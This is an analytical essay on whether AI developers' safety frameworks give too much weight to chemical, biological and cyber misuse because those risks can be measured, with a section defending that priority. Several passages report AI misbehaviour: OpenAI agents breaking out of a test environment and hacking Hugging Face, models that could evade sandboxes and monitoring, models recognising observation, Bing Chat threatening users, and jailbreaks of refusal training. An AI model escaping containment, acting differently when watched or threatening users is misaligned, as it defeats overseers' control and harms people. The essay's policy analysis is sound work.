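# Do AI developers' safety frameworks overweight chemical, biological and cyber misuse because it can be measured?

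## What the frameworks put first and what it would mean to overweight it

A safety framework is an AI developer's policy on which severe dangers it will look for in its own models, how capable a model must be before it counts as dangerous, and what protections the company will then add. Developers write these policies for frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The research organisation METR proposed the idea in 2023, and Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, dates its first framework to September of that year (Anthropic, 2026). METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts sixteen companies that promised at a summit in Seoul in May 2024 to write one, four that joined them later, and twelve that had published one by December 2025. The policies began as voluntary promises, but California and the European Union have since made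 parts of them legally required.

Most of these policies give a leading place to weapons and cyber misuse, meaning the use of a model to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons or to carry out cyberattacks. Critics say these risks lead because developers know how to test for them, and that dangers which are harder to test get too little attention, such as models that manipulate people at scale or escape their developers' control. Defenders answer that weapons and cyber misuse are the gravest risks of the next few years and the ones a developer can do most about.

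### From a risk to a release decision

The second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (15 April 2025) is fairly typical. OpenAI first chooses which categories of risk to track. It tracks three: biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (a model speeding up the research that produces better models). For each, it writes a threat model, which describes how an ability in the model could lead to deaths or losses on a very large scale. A risk must meet five criteria to be tracked, including that OpenAI can measure it.

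The frameworks also set capability thresholds, the levels of ability at which stronger protections are required. OpenAI has two, "High" and "Critical". In biology and chemistry, a model reaches "High" when it gives a novice, defined as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, meaningful help in creating a known biological or chemical threat. This help is called uplift, and it is the difference between what the novice can do with the model and what the same novice could do with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. A model reaches "Critical" when it enables an expert to develop a new agent as dangerous as the worst known ones, or when, connected to laboratory equipment, it can complete the whole process of making a biological threat without human involvement.

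OpenAI then tests the model against the thresholds, following a process described in a companion document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. Staff start with evaluations that are quick enough to run often. These are proxy tests, which measure something easier to observe that stands in for the real danger. A low score can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a high score does not establish that it has. OpenAI therefore adds slower evidence, such as attempts by human experts to draw out dangerous help and costly evaluations by outside parties, and then judges the evidence as a whole. It has at times treated a model as over the line because it could not rule the possibility out, without direct evidence that the model had got there. An announcement that a model has "reached High" may therefore mean that OpenAI has demonstrated a danger, or only that its tests can no longer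 rule one out.

When a model crosses a threshold, OpenAI must put safeguards in place. At High, it must have security controls while it develops the model and protections against misuse before outsiders get access. At Critical, the duty to protect against misuse starts earlier, during development, and OpenAI commits to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that would be good enough. OpenAI, which writes the rules and runs most of the tests, also decides whether to release the model. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes a recommendation, OpenAI's leadership approves or rejects it, and a committee of the board oversees the result.

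The upper threshold existed for years before its first known use, in August 2026. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that on 7 August the company judged that a model called Astra might have Critical cyber capabilities. By 1 September it was sure that Astra had them. In response to the first judgment, OpenAI began monitoring every use of Astra with tools and kept a significant number of Astra workloads paused until staff could move them to more secure systems, while workloads that already met the new rules went ahead. According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, the model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. Business Standard's *OpenAI says upcoming Astra model requires stronger safety guardrails* reports that before release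 OpenAI made Astra harder to use for harmful cyber work and planned to offer it first to a limited group. In the same article, an OpenAI vice president conceded that the measures would sometimes slow or stop legitimate work.

Other developers use variations of this scheme. METR found capability thresholds in nine of the twelve policies, conditions for halting deployment in nine, and conditions for halting development in eight. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", Microsoft grades each capability from low to critical, and xAI relies more than most on numerical benchmark scores. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* now lists thresholds in a table of recommendations for the whole industry.

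### The categories in force

The table gives the categories for six large developers. Two of the entries need some explanation.

OpenAI is revising its Preparedness Framework. In August 2026 it wrote that it would "evolve" the document because what it was seeing from upcoming models called for a broader approach. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) went further and reported that the company was rewriting the whole document. No replacement seems to have appeared by mid-November. OpenAI judged Astra against the existing thresholds on 1 September, and its news page *Safety* lists an updated Model Spec (the company's statement of how its models should behave) among the items from 7 October to 9 November, but no new Preparedness Framework. OpenAI has introduced some of the new practice without a new framework. Its *Managing frontier AI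 risk* (2026), posted on 18 November, describes a safety review that a model must pass at each stage, from training to internal use to public release. The table therefore includes the April 2025 version, along with the *Frontier Governance Framework*, which OpenAI (2026) published on 28 May to meet the new laws, while calling the older document the foundation of its approach.

Anthropic's policy has also changed since METR's survey, which describes version 2.2. That version covered CBRN weapons, autonomous AI research and cyber operations. Anthropic (2026) replaced it with version 3.0 in February and has amended the thresholds since. The entry below lists the main categories in Anthropic's August *Risk Report* (2026) and may not be exhaustive. The last four rows follow METR's survey and are accurate as of December 2025.

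| Developer | Framework and version | Risk categories |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Responsible Scaling Policy, version 3.0 (24 February 2026), since amended | Include novel biological and chemical weapons; automation of AI research; misalignment in high-stakes settings |
| OpenAI | Preparedness Framework, version 2 (15 April 2025) | Biological and chemical; cybersecurity; AI self-improvement |
| OpenAI | Frontier Governance Framework (28 May 2026) | Cyber offence; CBRN; harmful manipulation; loss of control |
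| Google DeepMind | Frontier Safety Framework, version 3.0 (as of December 2025) | CBRN; cyber; harmful manipulation; machine-learning research; misalignment |
| Meta | Frontier AI Framework (as of December 2025) | Cybersecurity; chemical and biological |
| Microsoft | Frontier Governance Framework (as of December 2025) | CBRN; offensive cyber operations; advanced autonomy, including AI research |
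| xAI | Risk Management Framework (as of December 2025) | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber weapons; loss of control |

Harmful manipulation is the use of a model to distort people's beliefs or choices at scale, for instance in an election. Loss of control means a model acting against its developers' intentions in ways they cannot reliably stop. People usually expect loss of control to come from misalignment, which means a model having aims its developers did not intend.

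The wider list of twelve policies shows the same pattern as the table. By a count of METR's entries, eleven of the twelve name biological or chemical weapons, and ten name cyber (eleven, if Cohere's mention of malware counts). Six name automated AI research. Three name misalignment or loss of control, and two more name some form of autonomy in the model. Two name persuasion or manipulation. Meta and G42, an Emirati company, list only weapons and cyber misuse, but most of the large developers' frameworks cover other risks too. METR puts automated AI research, which is not a misuse risk, among the three most common threat models.

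A risk's place on the list is also a poor measure of how much effort a company puts into it. Naming a risk takes little effort, and a company may still work on risks it leaves out. OpenAI says its other safety work covers many harms below the level its framework is meant for, and Anthropic says it limits its policy to "the catastrophic risks we prioritize most" and handles other obligations in separate documents.

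The label "CBRN" also obscures the fact that developers test very unevenly for the four kinds of weapon it covers. OpenAI promises safeguards against both biological and chemical threats but prioritizes biological tests and uses their results as the indicator for the whole category. The *Preparedness Framework* lists nuclear and radiological weapons as a subject for research rather than a tracked category. Meta's policy omits them, and G42's covers only biology. So when a developer reports on "CBRN risk", the evidence is largely about biology.

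OpenAI's reasons for this are mixed. It ranks biology above chemistry because biological weapons could do more harm. On nuclear weapons, it points to physical barriers, such as the difficulty of getting fissile material, and a defender of the frameworks could cite these as a reason to think a model adds little danger. But OpenAI also says that nobody can fully study the matter outside a classified setting, which a critic could cite as evidence that its priorities depend partly on what can be measured.

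Cyber misuse fits awkwardly under the heading "weapons of mass destruction", which people sometimes use for all these dangers but which ordinarily means nuclear, radiological, chemical and biological arms. Most cyberattacks cost money and disrupt services without killing anyone, and OpenAI defines its High cyber threshold as removing bottlenecks so that attackers could run many more operations of existing kinds. Only the Critical threshold, which includes hacking military and industrial systems, comes close to the phrase's usual meaning. An argument that works for engineered pathogens may therefore fail for cybercrime, so the two are best treated separately.

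Cyber capabilities also bear on the risk of losing control of a model. OpenAI observes that a model with strong hacking skills and enough autonomy could get past the company's own sandboxes (sealed environments for running untrusted software) and its monitoring. Something similar happened in July 2026, when, according to Business Standard, OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. No malicious user was involved. Testing for hacking ability therefore also helps developers assess loss of control, a risk that critics say they neglect. Because companies count this work under "cyber", the neglect is harder to measure than it looks from the table.

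### The streetlight

In *The Conduct of Inquiry* (1964), the philosopher Abraham Kaplan complained that behavioural scientists too often studied what their methods could reach, at the expense of what they wanted to know. He called this the principle of the drunkard's search, after an old joke about a man who loses his keys in a park but looks for them under a streetlight because the light is better there. It is now more commonly called the streetlight effect.

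The joke depends on the man knowing that his keys are in the park. Nobody has that knowledge about AI. If the keys might be anywhere, it is quite sensible to begin where one can see, and the mistake would lie in never going to fetch a torch. So the comparison does not settle much by itself, and it runs together three claims that can be true or false separately:

- Weapons and cyber misuse get more of developers' attention than other severe risks do.
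- They get it *because* developers can measure them, that is, because repeatable tests exist whose results bear on the real harm.
- They get more of it than they should.

Developers may have put biology first because a pandemic could kill millions, and only later built the tests, in which case measurability doesn't explain the priority. If measurability did decide the priorities, as critics claim, the measurable risks still wouldn't be overweighted if they also happen to be the worst ones, or the ones where effort achieves most. Companies might also put too much effort into weapons risks because governments care about weapons, which would be overweighting with a cause other than measurability.

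"More than they should" needs a definition. A developer *overweights* a risk when it puts effort into that risk beyond the point where the same effort would prevent more harm elsewhere. In symbols, let H(e) be the expected harm that a developer prevents by spending effort e on a risk. Weapons and cyber misuse (w) are overweighted if there is some other risk j for which

H′ⱼ(eⱼ) > H′ᵥᵥ(eᵥᵥ),

where H′ is the harm prevented by one more unit of effort at the present level of spending.

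Whether a risk is overweighted depends on how much the last person assigned to it adds, rather than on the team's total. Suppose, with invented numbers, that ninety people working on biological misuse prevent 9,000 expected deaths a year, while ten people working on manipulation prevent harm equivalent to 200 deaths. The biology team does five times as much good per person on average, but the easy work may be finished. If the ninetieth person on biology prevents 5 deaths and an eleventh person on manipulation would prevent the equivalent of 15, biology is overweighted, even though it is by far the graver risk and the better-run programme. If the ninetieth person instead prevents 50, biology is underweighted, even though it already has nine-tenths of the staff. Judging the balance therefore requires knowing each risk's tractability, meaning how much further effort would reduce it, as well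 as its severity and share of the budget.

The definition is clear enough but hard to apply. It requires comparing a pandemic with diffuse harm, which is spread over many people or events with no single catastrophe, and there is no agreed scale for doing so. It also assumes that effort can be moved between risks. Money and computing time are easier to move than people, since a virologist who writes laboratory questions cannot simply start studying deception in models next month. And some of the value of working on a poorly measured risk comes from learning how to measure it, which hardly shows up as harm prevented in the first year.

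Each claim needs different evidence. Attention can be measured by counting, preferably the tests that developers report in system cards (the documents they publish with each model) and, where disclosed, staff, money and safeguards. Judging the role of measurability means looking at the criteria developers wrote down and the risks they included or dropped, to see whether severity or the law would have produced the same list. The quality of the tests also matters, because if the biological tests are weak guides to who could really make a weapon, then biological risk is harder to measure than the critics suppose, and measurability cannot be the whole reason developers focus on it. Whether the weight is excessive depends partly on which risks are likely to do the most damage in the next few years, but mostly on what an extra researcher or an extra million dollars would achieve on manipulation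 or loss of control, where the evidence is thinnest.

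## The case that frameworks follow what can be measured

The critics' case is mainly about why the frameworks focus on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, and some of the best evidence for it comes from documents in which the same companies describe risk to different readers.

### Orphan risks

In July 2026, Andrew Maynard, who has worked for about ten years on how organisations handle neglected risks, published *Orphan risks at the frontier of artificial intelligence* on his site Future of Being Human. The paper compares safety and compliance documents that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta published between 2023 and 2026. Because the documents are dated and old versions survive, readers can see when a company added or removed a risk. Maynard finds that acute, quantifiable risks appear across the documents. Companies write fluently about harmful manipulation where the law requires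 it, but most of their voluntary frameworks leave it out. OpenAI, for example, tracked persuasion in 2023, dropped it in 2025 and resumed tracking it under a new name in 2026, after California and the European Union had passed new laws.

Maynard calls the neglected dangers "orphan risks". OpenAI said it would still handle persuasion through its usage policies and misuse investigations, and Maynard accepts that this work was real. But the work was now discretionary, with no published threshold and no promised response that outsiders could hold the company to.

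He identifies four filters that decide which risks tend to survive in a company's own framework: measurability, severity, auditability and competitive cost. On severity, OpenAI's framework covers only risks that could kill or gravely injure thousands of people or cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Auditability presumably means whether anyone can check that the company kept its promises, and competitive cost means what the company would lose to rivals by acting. A developer can refuse to explain how to culture a pathogen and lose few customers, whereas limits on persuasive writing would interfere with advertising, sales and campaign work that people pay for.

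The effect of measurability in particular is hard to isolate because the four filters tend to give the same result. Biological weapons pass all four fairly easily, and manipulation may well fail all four. The record is therefore better evidence that companies select risks than of which filter explains their choices. Separating the filters would require risks that pass some and fail others.

Maynard's other main idea is the "safety differential", the gap between the risks a company selects for itself and the risks regulators select for it. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) lists the four systemic risks in the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models as cyber offence, CBRN, loss of control and harmful manipulation. A rough comparison with the three categories in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework gives a differential of manipulation, loss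 of control, and radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI's list also includes AI self-improvement, which has no heading of its own on the EU's list.

A gap of this kind shows that the two lists differ, but the regulators' list could be the worse one. Regulators, who have no product to sell, also list weapons and cyber misuse, which a defender of the frameworks can take as independent support. A critic can reply that this support isn't very independent if regulators took their ideas of risk from the companies, or if they also preferred dangers that can be tested for.

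Maynard explains in *Just how good is Anthropic's Fable at researching and writing an academic paper?* that Anthropic's model Fable 5 drafted an earlier version of the paper under his direction, and that he then rewrote it himself over three days. Anthropic's model therefore helped gather the evidence about Anthropic and its rivals. The paper is a preprint, and the reviewers in the drafting process were simulations. But its central finding, that companies describe risk differently depending on who is asking, rests on public documents that anyone can compare.

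### Evidence that is easy to collect

Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, give a more general reason to expect such a bias. They are writing about lawmakers, some of whom want strong evidence of harm before they regulate AI. They point out that researchers cannot study everything equally well. A laboratory experiment can show what a model writes, but it can't show much about what happens to a society in which millions of people use the model. Evidence therefore accumulates on the questions that suit a laboratory. Someone who acts only on strong evidence will neglect the other questions, however large the harm, and may sincerely believe they are being neutral.

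Suppose, for illustration, that two dangers are equally real and equally bad, but a typical study would detect one 80% of the time and the other 10% of the time. A regulator who waits for a positive study will act on the easily studied danger eight times as often as on the other, even though nobody has judged it to be worse.

Casper and colleagues give social bias as an example. Developers can spot a model's openly hostile statements about a group and train it to stop making them, but the model may still associate different groups with different words and ideas, which is harder to see and remove. They also doubt that a standard test always measures what it is named for. They cite a study by Ren and others, which found that many of the harmlessness benchmarks it examined mostly tracked a model's general ability.

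They add two reasons that have little to do with how hard something is to study. First, companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users in 2023, and Microsoft never published a report on the incident. Second, companies do much of the research. In 2023, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and Meta were all among the twenty organisations with the most papers accepted at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference.

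Applying this to safety frameworks takes some care, because critics of the frameworks call the danger from weapons measurable, while some lawmakers debating regulation treated it as speculative. In 2024 Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress opposed a California AI bill, arguing that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties or creating harmful weapons. Casper and colleagues quote their letter as an example of asking for too much evidence.

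Lofgren wanted a record of harm, which biology lacks, whereas a framework needs a test that staff can run on a model before release, and biology has plenty of those. Sexual images made without the subject's consent already have real victims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names them, along with unlawful surveillance, among the prominent risks that frameworks emphasize less. Testing whether a model will produce such images would be easy, so measurability is a poor explanation for leaving them out, and the severity floor is a better one.

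Casper and colleagues propose fifteen regulatory goals that would make evidence easier to get, rather than asking governments to act without it. A safety framework could similarly list a poorly understood risk and commit the developer to studying it. OpenAI's 2026 governance framework comes fairly close to this on manipulation. Maynard notes that the company admits its approach there is exploratory and less developed than its other work.

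### One model, one catastrophe

A framework can exclude a danger before anyone has tried to test for it. Anthropic's first framework, from 2023, defined catastrophe as large-scale devastation, such as thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, that was "directly caused by an AI model and wouldn't have occurred without it". In *Measurement challenges in AI catastrophic risk governance and safety frameworks* (2024), Atoosa Kasirzadeh of Carnegie Mellon University objects both to the word "directly" and to the assumption that a single model will be responsible.

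The word "directly" excludes cases in which AI is one important cause among several. Her examples include an international AI arms race that makes war more likely, and misinformation that gradually erodes trust in democratic institutions. Considering one model at a time excludes harm that several models cause together. Attackers might combine models that are each safe alone, or automation might spread through many parts of an economy until the total effect is catastrophic, even though no single system's effect is.

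The requirement that the harm "wouldn't have occurred without" the model makes this worse. A propaganda campaign might use models from five companies and need any three of them to succeed. If one company withdrew its model, the campaign would still succeed. By Anthropic's definition, none of the five models caused the outcome, even though the campaign would have failed without AI. Each company could apply that definition honestly and conclude that the campaign fell outside its framework.

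Strictly speaking, this is an argument about definitions. Even if developers had an excellent test for manipulation, Anthropic's definition would still exclude a slow loss of public trust. But the definition does suit a testing programme, because developers test one model at a time and want a result they can attribute to it. Nobody can tell from the wording whether Anthropic chose it for that reason.

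Kasirzadeh suggests building simulators in which many models interact, and tools for tracing long chains of causes. She concedes that applying simulation results to the real world would be hard and that predicting indirect effects far ahead is enormously complex. These difficulties matter because a framework ties a duty to a finding about a model, and it is difficult to write such a duty for a harm that nobody can trace to a particular model. Anthropic has since replaced the policy she analysed, but her criticism of its threshold is still relevant. She complained that Anthropic gave no rigorous justification for drawing the line at thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars, and OpenAI adopted almost the same threshold in April 2025.

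### How a test attracts more tests

The developers' own industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, has described part of what the critics object to. Its members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Its *Issue Brief* on biosafety thresholds (2025) compares capability thresholds with risk thresholds, which would state an unacceptable probability or amount of harm. The Forum describes capability thresholds as "more measurable than risk thresholds" but "a less direct measure of ultimate risk". It calls them a compelling compromise and reports that they have become the most common kind in biosafety.

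One can see what gets lost by writing the extra harm from a model in a year as

N × (p₁ − p₀) × L,

where N is the number of serious attempts to make a weapon, p₁ and p₀ are the chances that an attempt succeeds with and without the model, and L is the loss if it does. A capability test bears on p₁ − p₀, the uplift. It gives no information about N. Suppose a model raises the chance of success from 1% to 3%. With ten serious attempts a year, that means one extra successful attack every five years. With one attempt every fifty years, it means one every 2,500 years. The test result is the same in both cases and the risk differs by a factor of 500.

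The Forum acknowledges these limits. It says that information may not be enough without a laboratory and dangerous materials, so developers should use the threshold mainly to decide on further assessment or safeguards. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that frameworks often do not explicitly link capabilities to their potential real-world effects. The 2026 report adds that they typically lack the explicit quantitative risk thresholds used in other industries, such as aviation and nuclear power.

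This is good evidence that developers accepted less direct indicators of biological risk because they could measure them, but it only concerns how they measure risk within biology. Critics also need to show that the same preference determines which dangers developers measure at all. The most plausible mechanism is a feedback loop. Once researchers find a way to test for a danger, a developer can write a threshold that refers to the test. The threshold creates a recurring need for results, which attracts money and specialists, who build better tests.

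The Forum's brief illustrates the beginning and the end of this loop. Its members' biosafety thresholds are mostly slight variations on one idea: whether a model significantly helps people with limited scientific expertise to obtain, produce or use a biological weapon. The Forum then lists five abilities that developers should test for and matches them with suitable methods, including benchmarks, laboratory tasks and uplift studies. It leaves other threat models for future work. The middle of the loop, where a threshold brings in money and people, is plausible but still conjecture. It could be checked by comparing grants and job advertisements in a field before and after developers adopted a threshold there.

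If the loop exists, it can turn a small lead into a large one. Suppose the field begins with four tests for biology and one for manipulation, and the chance that a new test covers a subject is proportional to the number of tests that subject already has. When there are fifty tests, the expected split is about forty for biology and ten for manipulation. The gap would grow from three tests to thirty even if nobody ever compared the two dangers.

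The same process can keep a risk off the list. In the March 2025 version of its framework, Anthropic acknowledged that highly persuasive models could be dangerous but wrote that "this capability is not yet sufficiently understood to include in our current commitments". Collman, Rogero and Brewer (2025), in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, reply that not understanding a danger is no reason to think it is small. A company that leaves out a risk for this reason also sets itself no deadline for understanding it.

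Developers may have first chosen biology for its severity, in which case the loop amplified a sensible choice. Outside forces can also break the loop, as the law did for manipulation and events may be doing for loss of control. The safety process that OpenAI described in November 2026 includes sealed environments during research, alignment tests and close monitoring during internal use, and protection against both misalignment and misuse after release.

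### Critics who want different things

People who agree that the frameworks focus too much on weapons and cyber misuse disagree about where the effort should go instead. Some, including Maynard and Kasirzadeh in much of their work, are most concerned with diffuse harm that is already happening or building up slowly. Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, holds a similar view. TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026) reports that he considers fears of an unstoppable AI takeover overblown and sees centralized control of AI, and so of what people read and hear, as the biggest danger.

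Critics of this kind would have to show that many small harms add up to something comparable with a rare catastrophe, that AI substantially increases those harms, and that developers are well placed to reduce them. The harm from a manipulative message depends on the platform that spreads it, on election law and on the people who read it, and a developer controls none of these. A few developers already look beyond catastrophe. METR notes that NVIDIA and Cohere emphasize domain-specific risks in their frameworks.

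The essay *A big-tent or small-tent AI safety movement?* fits neither side well. It accepts that societies invest far too little in defenses against pandemics and severe cyberattacks, and cites a 2019 estimate that adequate pandemic preparedness would cost most countries one or two dollars per person per year. But it regards AI as an amplifier of existing dangers, and it objects to treating biological risk as an "AI safety" problem to be solved by methods such as alignment. On this view, even if biological risk is among the gravest, assigning one more researcher to it could be a poor use of a developer's money if the same money would do more in public health.

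The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research organisation concerned with superintelligent AI, has a quite different complaint. Aaron Scher of MIRI told TVW that the field is trying to build AI far smarter than all humans without knowing how to do so safely. Collman and colleagues, writing in a MIRI series but giving their own views, compare a developer to someone crossing a minefield, who must avoid the mines he can detect, get better at detecting them, and avoid those he can't yet detect. They reviewed five frameworks and found that most make some attempt to avoid detectable dangers but largely ignore undetectable ones. They want developers to estimate the total risk, including the part from dangers nobody has thought of, and to stop when it exceeds the expected benefits. They take industries such as nuclear power as their model. *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety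 Frameworks* (2025) also borrowed from such industries when it assessed twelve frameworks on 65 criteria.

A new threshold for manipulation would not satisfy these critics, because it would only add one more specific danger to detect. To justify moving effort from weapons to loss of control, they would need to show that loss of control is likely enough to matter and that work on it helps even without trustworthy tests. The second point may be getting harder to show. In a *Personal Statement on AI Risk*, a researcher who has been at OpenAI for almost five years argues that models increasingly recognise when people are watching them, so future experiments will reveal almost nothing new about how they would behave unobserved. If that is right, moving staff from biological tests to alignment tests would achieve little, and the argument would instead support slowing or stopping development.

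*Mind the Gap*, by Heidy Khlaaf, Sarah Myers West and Meredith Whittaker, concerns conventional military use. Armed forces can use commercial models, as authorised customers, for work such as surveillance and choosing targets. Safeguards that stop a novice from making a pathogen do not prevent this. It is a case of the streetlight effect only if developers leave military use out because they cannot measure it. That seems doubtful, since a company can find out what it has sold to an army more easily than what a terrorist might do. Maynard's filter of competitive cost looks like a better explanation, perhaps together with politics. TVW reports that the US government lets its intelligence agencies screen frontier models before release under a voluntary arrangement, so part of the state whose use is in question also helps to vet the models. These critics would still have to show that military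 use of the models does serious additional harm and that a developer's refusal would prevent it, given that an army might buy from someone else.

The disagreement between these camps became visible after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. Common Dreams' *Calls for Guardrails Grow as OpenAI Discloses 'Unprecedented' Autonomous Cyber Attack* quotes Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, rejecting the terms "rogue" and "loss of human control". She thought people were mistaking a faulty reward function for autonomy in a system doing a task it had been given. David Krueger, who co-wrote *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, said in the same article that he would celebrate when OpenAI stopped putting his life at risk. If OpenAI responded by moving staff from biological misuse to containing its own models, Krueger might consider that a correction, while Khlaaf could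 reasonably see it as more effort spent on a misdescribed problem.

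## The case that weapons and cyber misuse belong first

Even if the critics' account of how the frameworks developed is mostly right, developers may still have arrived at a sensible list. Weapons and cyber misuse might belong first because the harm could be so large, because developers are well placed to prevent it, because a safety promise needs a test that outsiders can check, or because other rules cover the remaining risks. These arguments are independent of one another, and some are much stronger for biology than for cyber.

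### One success is enough

A safety framework can force a company to delay or withhold a product, which is expensive, so it makes sense to reserve frameworks for very large harms. In *A Sketch of Potential Tripwire Capabilities for AI*, Holden Karnofsky (2024) says that, in principle, a safeguard should reduce the expected damage by more than it costs, including the benefits people lose while they wait. By this test, a delay that costs $1 billion breaks even if it removes a 1% chance of a $100 billion disaster, but if the disaster would cost only $1 billion, the delay breaks even only if the disaster was otherwise certain.

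This is the reason for a severity floor, the minimum harm a risk must be able to cause for a framework to cover it. OpenAI puts its floor at thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Karnofsky looked for threats with some real chance of causing more than $100 billion in damage, or a substantial chance of causing more than $10 billion. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025), developers have no standard figure but generally have in mind severe harm to many people or tens of billions of dollars in damage. The British government calls an event catastrophic if it causes more than 1,000 deaths or tens of billions of pounds in damage.

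A pandemic can far exceed all of these floors. Karnofsky's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (Carnegie Endowment, 2024) cites estimates that COVID-19 caused 7 to 13 million excess deaths and would cost $13.8 trillion in output by 2024. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack did an estimated $10 billion of damage, which roughly meets the lower of Karnofsky's two floors but is at most a tenth of OpenAI's.

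The floor does not by itself exclude slow harms, since a million frauds a day at $1,000 each would cost about $365 billion a year. A separate criterion tends to exclude them. OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires a tracked risk to be "instantaneous or irremediable" as well as severe. The thinking is that people can notice a slow harm and respond, whereas nobody can recall a pathogen. But a slow harm can also be irremediable, and critics could argue that a lasting loss of trust in elections is an example.

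Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has warned for years that AI could help people develop biological or chemical weapons (Fortune, 2026). He wrote in his January 2026 essay, *The Adolescence of Technology*, that few people have both the motive and the ability to kill on a very large scale. Someone who could release a plague is probably a trained molecular biologist with a promising career and a lot to lose. A disturbed loner who wants to kill strangers might carry out a school shooting but could not release a plague.

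Skilled people have sometimes carried out attacks. Amodei mentions Theodore Kaczynski, the mathematician known as the Unabomber; Bruce Ivins, a biodefence researcher who seems to have been behind the anthrax attacks of 2001; and the cult Aum Shinrikyo, which killed 14 people with sarin on the Tokyo subway in 1995. None of them used a contagious agent, which Amodei thinks was beyond even their abilities. He fears that a capable model could coach an average person through the work over weeks or months and help when something went wrong, much as technical support does. A loner who wanted to kill people would then be as able as a virologist to do it, without a virologist's reasons for restraint.

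Some invented numbers illustrate Amodei's worry. Suppose 30,000 people have the skill to make and release a dangerous pathogen, one person in a million wants to commit mass murder, and the skill and the wish are unrelated. The expected number of people with both is 0.03. If a model gave the skill to 300 million people, that number would rise to 300. Amodei suspects that the skill and the wish are negatively correlated, which would make the present number even lower and the increase larger.

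Amodei thinks the best objection is one he rarely hears, that people who could carry out such an attack may not want to. A pathogen may infect the attacker, it is hard to aim at particular victims, and it takes months of careful work that most disturbed people lack the patience for. If only one in a thousand of the 300 would choose a pathogen and keep at it, the expected number of attackers falls to 0.3. The model still multiplies the danger by ten thousand, but nobody has measured the fraction that determines whether the world should expect several attackers or probably none. Amodei replies that ideological terrorists are often patient, and that an attack has to succeed only once.

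His argument is mostly about how many people would try, which capability tests can't measure, so good test results don't confirm its most important step. Anyone persuaded by it is worried about biology for reasons that didn't come from a benchmark, which counts against the claim that developers care about bioweapons because they can test for them.

The critics' best answer is in the next part of Amodei's essay, where he writes that people should worry "likely substantially more so" about the use of AI to seize or hold power, by means such as autonomous weapons, mass surveillance and personalised propaganda. None of the frameworks in the earlier table has a main heading for this risk, although harmful manipulation covers part of it. If the head of Anthropic ranks the seizure of power above bioterrorism, severity alone can't explain why developers put bioweapons first.

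A defender might say that Amodei's remedies are mainly for governments, such as refusing to sell advanced chips to China and limiting what democracies may do to their own citizens. But this argument is about who can act, and it doesn't cover AI companies' own conduct. Amodei includes AI companies among those who might abuse AI for power, because they could use their products to influence tens or hundreds of millions of users, and a company can write a policy about that.

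The argument from severity is much weaker for cyber. Amodei gives it less space than biology because cyberattacks are far less likely to kill people and defenders have a better chance of keeping up with attackers. A pathogen spreads by itself, while detection, vaccines and treatment have to reach huge numbers of people quickly. Karnofsky also thought the case for very high damages was probably weaker for cyber than for some other risks, and noted that yearly losses from major attacks seemed to be falling. Both wrote before OpenAI judged that Astra had reached its Critical cyber threshold, and past losses are a poorer guide to the damage a model that capable could do. Even so, most of the deaths in the severity argument would come from pandemics.

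### Who is in a position to stop it

A company that runs a model can refuse to let it help someone make a weapon. Developers train their models to turn down dangerous requests, but users can often get around this training with particular patterns of dialogue, known as jailbreaks. Since mid-2025, Anthropic has therefore also used a classifier that detects and blocks bioweapon-related output, which adds noticeably to its running costs. Developers can also vet customers before giving them access to the most dangerous abilities. They must protect a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because anyone who steals them can undo the refusal training.

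The kind of help Amodei describes gives a developer many opportunities to intervene. Suppose an attacker needs twenty dangerous exchanges with the model and the classifier has a 20% chance of catching each one. If those chances are independent, it will catch at least one about 99% of the time. The true figure would be lower, because a trick that fools a classifier once will probably fool it again. But a mediocre classifier can still be a serious obstacle to someone who needs weeks of advice.

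Developers often see very little of the information needed to judge diffuse harms. When somebody asks for a paragraph attacking a political candidate, the developer sees a fairly ordinary writing request. A social media platform can see that ten thousand accounts have posted the paragraph, and a court can decide whether it is defamatory. Karnofsky uses fraud as an example: early incidents might lead banks to invest in better detection, perhaps using the same AI, before the losses become enormous. He concedes that advance commitments are poorly suited to such harms, and that it may be best to watch for them and react.

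The main weakness in the leverage argument is that an attacker needs only one capable model and can choose the one with the worst safeguards. Amodei acknowledges that some companies have no classifiers and that nothing requires the others to keep theirs. He worries about a prisoner's dilemma in which each company saves money by removing them. Karnofsky expects any given capability to become cheaper and easier to produce, which will bring in more developers. And when a company publishes a model's weights, users can remove its safeguards. So a careful developer's leverage lasts roughly until a company with weak safeguards has a good enough model. That time may be valuable, particularly if governments use it to prepare, but the protection is temporary unless other developers adopt similar safeguards.

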